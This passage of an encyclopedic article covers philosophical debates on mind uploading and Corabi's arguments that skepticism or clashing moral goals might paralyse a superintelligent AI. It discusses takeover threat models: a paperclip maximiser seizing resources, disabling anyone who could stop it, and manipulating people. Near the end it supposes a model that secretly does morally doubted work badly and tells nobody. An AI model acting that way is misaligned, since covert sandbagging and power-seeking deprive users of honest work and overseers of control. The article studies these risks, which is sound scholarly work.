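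They also have an argument about copies that is specific to gradual uploading. They claim that if the procedure preserves continuity of consciousness, that continuity can be duplicated in several places, as when one person is gradually uploaded to two computers. One person cannot be two people, so continuity of consciousness would presumably not be enough to make either upload the original. Chalmers doubts the first step. A second computer that merely recorded what the brain was doing would be a backup and not part of Dave's mind, while two computers that both helped to run the brain would be best regarded as a single system. If they later separated, Dave would have undergone fission, which is a puzzle for everyone, whether or not they upload. This is a good defence against the charge that uploading creates a new problem, but it requires accepting that a stream of consciousness could divide,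 so Chalmers can infer survival from continuity only where there is no division.

Corabi and Schneider responded to him and maintained their position in "If You Upload, Will You Survive?" (2014), a chapter in the same collection that reprinted his discussion of uploading. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, there is "considerable reason" to be pessimistic about instantaneous destructive uploading and "good reason" to be pessimistic about the gradual kind. They doubt that either would preserve the person's identity or even produce a "continuation" of the person.

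Corabi and Schneider seem to use "continuation" to mean a later being who need not be strictly identical to the original but whose relation to the original is as good as survival, or nearly so. The two people in Parfit's fission case would be examples. The word also suits the four-dimensional view, on which tomorrow's stage of you is never identical to today's and the question is whether it continues the same life.

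Denying that uploads are even continuations of the original person blocks the easy reply that uploading preserves what matters even if identity is lost, but it is a much stronger claim than denying identity. DigiDave would have Dave's memories, plans and affections because Dave had them, so anyone who denies that DigiDave continues Dave's life must rely heavily on the gap in space. Chalmers is tempted by the opposite extreme, that there are no deep facts about survival and people simply care about some connections to the future more than others. On that view, if people came to care about their uploads as they now care about their later selves, uploading would be on a par with living until next year.

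### Wiley and Koene's objection

Wiley and Koene argue that gradual and instantaneous uploading must both preserve identity or both fail to. They list Corabi and Schneider's 2012 article among opposing works that accept gradual replacement but dismiss scanning and copying as the creation of someone else. This misreports Corabi and Schneider's position, though Wiley and Koene may have meant the citation to cover only the dismissal of scanning and copying. Corabi and Schneider also think that the two procedures must have the same result, but they think that neither preserves identity.

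Wiley and Koene reach their conclusion in two steps, assuming that every procedure ends with physically identical artificial brains. They first compare a brain built elsewhere from a scan with one in which all the neurons are replaced instantly in place. The obvious difference is distance, but an artificial neuron cannot occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces. Even with replacement in place, each neuron's function therefore jumps about 10 to 100 microns, and over a whole brain these jumps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. It would be strange if people could survive jumps of a few microns but not of a few metres. Wiley and Koene think that minds have no location and so cannot jump at all.

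The second step concerns speed. A procedure lasting 100 days would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second, and one lasting a day about a million. If slow replacement preserves the person and instantaneous replacement does not, then either people start to die at some exact speed, or faster procedures produce people who are only partly the original. Wiley and Koene find both ideas unbelievable because the resulting brains are the same down to the last atom.

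In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber defends the view that Corabi and Schneider attack. He observes that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects. A tree can exchange all its cells over the years and remain the same tree, but if every cell were destroyed and replaced at once, the result would be a new tree, even if the new cells matched the old ones perfectly. He explains this by immanent causation, in which a thing's own earlier states cause its later ones. New parts gradually become established and then help to sustain the object. If all the parts change at once, no established parts remain to do this.

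He illustrates the idea with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part is replaced per unit of time, 97 of the 100 parts are established at any moment. At five per unit the number is 85, at ten it is 70, and with instantaneous replacement it is zero. Many philosophers think that a person survives as long as their brain survives and continues to support a mind. If they are right, and if the gradually altered brain remains the same brain, people could survive gradual uploading but not instantaneous uploading.

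Weber's reply seems to meet the objection that speed could not matter. It also gives optimists an answer to Corabi and Schneider about gradual uploading, since small jumps by the parts do no harm if the whole keeps sustaining itself. But a lot depends on how long a part takes to become established, which Weber stipulates for his example and no experiment has measured for artificial neurons. If it takes a day, only about 1% of the brain would be new at any time in Wiley and Koene's 100-day procedure, but the entire brain would be new by the end of the one-day procedure. If it takes an hour, the one-day procedure would never leave more than about 4% of the brain new. So the same operation could count as safe or fatal depending on this unmeasured time. Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases of survival, and that this is harder to believe about oneself than about a tree.

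### Consciousness and the extended mind

Corabi and Schneider returned to the subject in "Cyborg Divas and Hybrid Minds" (2021) and also considered devices that enhance a brain without replacing all of it. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they argue that the aspects of cognition central to personal identity are those surrounding consciousness, and that a person does not survive an enhancement that fails to preserve consciousness. This fits their earlier work if consciousness is necessary but not sufficient for survival. If it is sufficient, and Chalmers is right that consciousness would last through gradual replacement, they would have to give up their pessimism about gradual uploading.

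This position favours caution in practice. Schneider and Mandik describe a precautionary stance on which people should not enhance their brains unless someone has confirmed that consciousness survives the change. Mandik has also explored the opposite attitude, which he calls metaphysical daring. People who risk uploading would make many more copies of themselves, and so might have a Darwinian advantage over cautious people, even though they could not be certain that they had survived.

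In their 2021 chapter, Corabi and Schneider disagree with several defenders of the extended mind, including Andy Clark, Robert Clowes and Klaus Gärtner. Clowes and Gärtner were also two of the book's three editors, and their own chapter, "Slow Continuous Mind Uploading", comes right after this one. Defenders of the extended mind hold that the physical basis of a mind can include things outside the nervous system, such as a notebook where someone records what they would otherwise have to remember. This view seems to make gradual uploading possible. If a notebook can be part of someone's mind, so can an implant or an online service, and a person might move more and more of their thinking into such devices until little depended on the brain.

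Schneider and Mandik acknowledge that brain implants make a better case for the extended mind than notebooks do. An implant could exchange signals with the brain as one brain region does with another, whereas a notebook's owner has to read it. Schneider and Mandik leave open whether consciousness, as opposed to information processing, could extend into silicon. Under Corabi and Schneider's condition, this is the question that matters for survival. A device could store all of someone's appointments and half their memories, and count as part of their mind in Clark's sense, but still be unable to keep them alive once their brain was gone. Defenders of the extended mind could accept this about notebooks and still argue that a well-connected enough implant would help produce experience. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time would support them, but only for implants that do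 exactly what the neurons did, and people usually buy an enhancement because it does something else.

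## Arguments that a superintelligent AI might be unable to act

Corabi's papers on uploading concern minds that start out human. In two 2017 papers, he turned to artificial minds that engineers might build from scratch and asked whether philosophers worry too much about them.

Corabi answers a worry that he describes in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* (2017). Some theorists believe that superintelligent minds might easily destroy human civilization even if destroying it was not a high priority for them. In the usual example, engineers tell an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. Energy, raw materials and staying switched on would all help it do this, so a capable enough AI might take the resources people live on and disable anyone who could stop it. Nearly any other goal would give it the same reasons. In a well-known statement quoted in the magazine Skeptic, Eliezer Yudkowsky,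 who has warned about AI for many years, says that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...".

This reasoning assumes that an AI able to do such things would do them. Corabi gives two separate reasons to doubt this. An AI might be unable to convince itself that it has good reason to believe anything about the world, or it might adopt several goals that it cannot reconcile.

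### Paralysis by doubt

Philosophical skepticism is the position that we lack knowledge, or good reason for belief, in some large area, such as the external world or the future. (This has nothing to do with skepticism about whether AI is dangerous. Yampolskiy (2021), who surveys that kind, keeps it apart from the idea of a skeptical superintelligence.) Corabi, in *Superintelligent AI and Skepticism*, grants that the fear of destruction is "not without merit" but thinks it may be overstated. His argument is roughly this:

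1. A superintelligent AI may run into skeptical problems.
2. Its superintelligence cannot help it to solve them.
3. Humans face the same problems but act anyway, because of certain quirks of their psychology.
4. A superintelligent AI may lack those quirks.
5. So it may become paralysed where a human would carry on.

The second step may be right even though a superintelligence is supposed to be better than us at solving problems, because more intelligence doesn't obviously help with skeptical problems. If someone were feeding an AI false sensor readings, better sensors would only give it more false readings. If it wondered whether the future will resemble the past, it could point out that the future always has so far, but that is a fact about the past. Some philosophers think that skepticism has a solution, for example that a belief can count as knowledge if a reliable process produced it,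 even if the believer can't prove that the process is reliable. If they are right, a superintelligence might find the solution convincing and get on with its work.

The third step has a famous precedent in David Hume. Falkenstein, in *Hume, Enquiry XII*, explains that Hume surveyed skeptical arguments against the senses and even against intuition and demonstration. Hume also imagined that if people really lived by such arguments, all conversation and action would stop, and everyone would sit in a stupor until they starved. He did not expect this to happen, because nature is too strong for principle. People get hungry or bored, or a friend visits, and the doubts fade. Corabi is in effect asking about a mind to which Hume's reassurance might not apply.

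An AI might have better grounds than we do for some of these doubts, such as the suspicion that the world is a simulation. People have little specific evidence for this, but developers routinely train and test AI systems in simulated environments, and an AI could know that systems like it spend much of their time there.

### Acting on a small chance

The objections in this part, and the later ones about moral uncertainty and redesign, apply familiar ideas from decision theory and engineering to Corabi's arguments. Nobody seems to have published them as replies to him.

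The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that it lives in the ordinary world, where a certain project would achieve 100 units of whatever it wants, and a 90% chance that it is in a skeptical scenario where nothing it does has any effect.

| Scenario | Credence | Value of acting | Value of doing nothing |
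|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| Nothing it does matters | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected value** | | **10** | **0** |

The AI should act even if its credence in the ordinary world is one in a million, because the expected value would still be 0.0001, which is above zero. The second scenario doesn't affect the decision, however probable it is, because it gives the AI no reason to prefer one option to the other.

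To block this, Corabi would need skeptical scenarios that recommend opposite actions. For example, a deceiver might have arranged things so that the project would destroy 100 units of what the AI wants. If the AI assigns a probability of 10% to this scenario, 10% to the ordinary world and 80% to the pointless world, the expected value of acting is 10 − 10 = 0, the same as doing nothing. But if it assigns only 9% to the deceiver, the expected value of acting rises to 1. The balance would have to be exact for every project the AI might consider, and even then the AI could break the tie by tossing a coin.

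Very large stakes cause more trouble. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million units contributes −1,000, which far outweighs the 10 in the table. And if an action would bring infinite gains in some scenarios and infinite losses in others, the sum is undefined. Critics of Pascal's wager raise a similar problem, since for every god who rewards believers one can imagine another who punishes them. An AI that took all such possibilities seriously and had no rule for dismissing far-fetched ones could be unable to choose an action.

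The AI might also refuse to assign exact probabilities, since a skeptic could fairly ask where the 10% came from. Suppose it keeps 10% for the ordinary world but can only place the deceiver's probability between 5% and 15%. Then the expected value of acting lies between −5 and 5. A cautious AI, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, would do nothing, because inaction has a value of zero. But that zero was only a stipulation, and a deceiver could just as easily have made inaction disastrous. Someone who doubts that the future will resemble the past has no grounds for assuming that doing nothing is safe.

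The most radical reply on Corabi's behalf is that an AI could doubt the calculation itself, since skeptical arguments also threaten arithmetic and logic. This seems to prove too much. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts an argument's premises but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds the premise that it follows from them, then another that it follows from the enlarged set, and so on forever. Any reasoner must at some point draw a conclusion without a further argument for doing so. An AI that never did this would be unable to think, let alone act, and so would not be superintelligent.

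So Corabi's argument requires an AI that has the habits that take it from premises to conclusions but lacks the ones that take it from conclusions to action. Such a system is possible, but it's hard to see how training would produce it. Developers reward systems for completing tasks, and one that tried to answer Hume's skeptical arguments before each task would score badly. Training could therefore instil quirks in an AI much as evolution did in us. Perhaps the AI would later examine itself, decide that these quirks were errors in its reasoning, and delete them. But an AI that wants paperclips has a good reason to keep any quirk that helps it make them, at least until it already has the doubts that would stop it from acting.

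### Conflicting moral goals

In *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, the AI does not have to doubt the external world, and may have enormous knowledge of it. Corabi argues that the motivation of such an AI will be more complicated than most theorists have supposed. In outline:

1. A superintelligent AI could reason about morality as well as about engineering.
2. This reasoning might affect which goals it adopts.
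3. Some of those goals might conflict.
4. If the AI could not settle the conflict, it might be unable to act.

For instance, an AI built to make paperclips might conclude that it ought to reduce suffering, and also that it ought never to use people merely as a means. Building a factory that displaced a village might help it make paperclips and reduce suffering, but violate the rule against using people. Corabi calls the resulting inability to act "a realistic possibility". He says no firm conclusions are available yet, and offers the paper as a framework for further work.

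Many writers on AI risk would reject the second step. They accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, takes the contrary view seriously. On that view, other things being equal, a more intelligent person should know more and be better at reasoning and learning, including about morality. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception.

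Dung nevertheless defends the orthogonality thesis and concludes that a superintelligence could have bad goals. An agent can be good at working out what morality requires without wanting to do it. A paperclip maximiser might predict perfectly what the wisest moral philosopher would advise, use the prediction to manipulate people, and feel no conflict. The example of the scientists is weak evidence about such a machine, because their human emotions and upbringings may explain their politics better than their intelligence does.

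Dung's conclusion does not refute Corabi's, because one superintelligence could have bad goals while another was torn between several. But it does make Corabi's possibility less comforting. His argument requires moral reasoning to change what the AI wants without giving it a single coherent set of goals. If moral reasoning has no effect on the AI's goals, it will keep pursuing its original ones, such as making paperclips. If the effect is complete, the AI will not be paralyzed but will act on whatever moral view it has reached, which might be a good outcome.

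### A rule for moral uncertainty

People are often torn between moral views too, and philosophers have proposed rules for acting under moral uncertainty. One rule handles moral views the way the earlier example handled skeptical scenarios. The agent rates how good each option would be according to each view, and weights the ratings by how probable it thinks each view is.

A hypothetical AI could test a promising vaccine on people without asking them, recruit volunteers (which is slower), or do nothing. It assigns 60% probability to a welfare view, on which only people's wellbeing matters, and 40% to a view that puts people's rights first.

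| Option | Welfare view (60%) | Rights view (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test without asking | 100 | −100 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Recruit volunteers | 80 | 20 | 48 + 8 = 56 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two views disagree about the first option, but the AI isn't stuck. It recruits volunteers.

An obvious objection is that the two columns may not use the same scale, so a rights violation worth −100 may not be as bad as 100 units of welfare are good. If one unit on the rights scale is worth only a tenth as much as a unit of welfare, testing the vaccine without asking scores 60 − 4 = 56 and recruiting volunteers scores 48 + 0.8 = 48.8, so the AI should test without asking. It is alarming that this decision could depend on an exchange rate. But no exchange rate favours doing nothing, because recruiting volunteers is better than doing nothing on both views.

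Corabi's argument is stronger if there are no volunteers to recruit. The welfare view then favours testing without consent, and the rights view favours doing nothing. Under the rule, the AI should do nothing if a unit of rights is worth more than one and a half units of welfare, and go ahead if it is worth less. If there is no fact about what it is worth, the rule gives no answer. The AI could switch to a rule that needs no exchange rate, such as acting on the view it finds most probable, and test the vaccine. But it might be uncertain which rule is right. It would then need a rule for choosing between rules, and might be uncertain about that too.

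This regress seems to be the strongest support for Corabi's argument. People escape it by losing patience or running out of time, and a machine with no deadline and no impatience might not. But the regress begins only when the views conflict and no option is better than inaction according to all of them, so an AI that hesitated in such cases could still do a great deal. This selective paralysis is perhaps the best kind for humanity, since seizing control of the world is the sort of plan on which moral views are likely to clash with an AI's other goals. However, it would protect us only if the AI gave real weight to the views that condemn the plan, which returns us to Dung's point about caring.

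### Whether developers would repair a stalled system

If a company spent billions on a superintelligence that did nothing but wonder whether the world exists, the company would probably retrain or replace it.

Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, published before either of Corabi's papers, distinguishes unsolved problems that we can rationally expect to solve from those that we cannot. He uses the distinction to argue against delaying AI because of the danger of an unfriendly superintelligence. The distinction is less reassuring when applied to Corabi's argument, because a stalled AI looks like a problem that engineers could expect to solve. They would notice it at once and have strong commercial reasons to fix it, and the AI would presumably be too paralysed to resist. They could fix it without answering the skeptic, by limiting how long the system deliberates or making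 it ignore scenarios below a certain probability. This would give the AI the sort of quirk that Corabi thinks protects us from doubt, and would remove the paralysis that had protected us from the AI.

More than one developer may also build a superintelligence. If ten did, and each system independently had a 90% chance of stalling, the chance that at least one would not stall would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Corabi could reply that the chances are not independent. If skepticism has no solution, and any mind that reflects hard enough will see through any quirks its makers gave it, then all ten systems might stall for the same reason. That claim would be much stronger than his, which is only that a superintelligence may lack the quirks.

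### The 2025 talk and interviews

Eight years later, Corabi returned to the idea that doubt could paralyse an AI in a talk called "A Collapsing Superintelligent AI?" at MindFest, an annual conference at Florida Atlantic University run by a centre that his co-author Susan Schneider directs. According to Closer To Truth, he argued that future AI, however advanced, may become paralysed by skeptical challenges that human minds get past through their "evolved psychology". So the quirks described in the 2017 paper are at least partly products of evolution, which was also the starting point of Corabi's dissertation. The summary of the talk covers only the skeptical argument, not the one about conflicting moral goals.

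Robert Lawrence Kuhn, the host of Closer To Truth, interviewed Corabi at the conference, and the programme released the conversation as an 80-minute podcast on 16 May 2025. They discussed superintelligence, whether AI could be conscious, and whether uploading could give people virtual immortality. They also discussed whether theology and Jesuit philosophy can help us understand AI, the soul and the afterlife, and whether hell can be logically justified. (Saint Joseph's is a Jesuit university.) A separate Closer To Truth interview on virtual immortality also covered theological and philosophical issues. Corabi's papers on hell and his papers on uploading rarely refer to the same debates, but both concern what would have to be true for a person to live after death.

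### Evidence from current models

One theme of Florida Atlantic University's *MindFest 2025* was the rise of agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These systems are better known for overconfidence than for excessive doubt, since they sometimes state falsehoods confidently. This is only weak evidence against Corabi's argument, which concerns what might happen to a far more capable mind. Current systems may lack such doubts just as a student who has never read Hume isn't troubled by the problem of induction.

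Current systems can also complete increasingly long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found rapid growth in the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Corabi does not say that hesitation grows steadily with ability. If he did, some sign of it might be expected by now. METR's tasks, which largely involve software, also come with a goal and do not require a model to decide whether the world is real or what is worth doing in it.

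Moral conflict does not necessarily stop a system from acting either. A model with ethical doubts about a research task could refuse openly, but it could also carry on, do the work less well and tell nobody. A superintelligence that responded to moral doubt in the second way would act selectively and hide the fact, which is more worrying than one that could not act.

Current models are an unreliable guide to how a superintelligence would behave. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against treating intelligence as a single scale on which machines climb past humans. It defends a view on which a system can have outstanding general intelligence and still make surprising errors, and on which excellent performance on one type of task does not show broader ability. Whether a model can write software for a day without faltering, or falters over a research task, therefore does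 not show how well it would choose its own goals.
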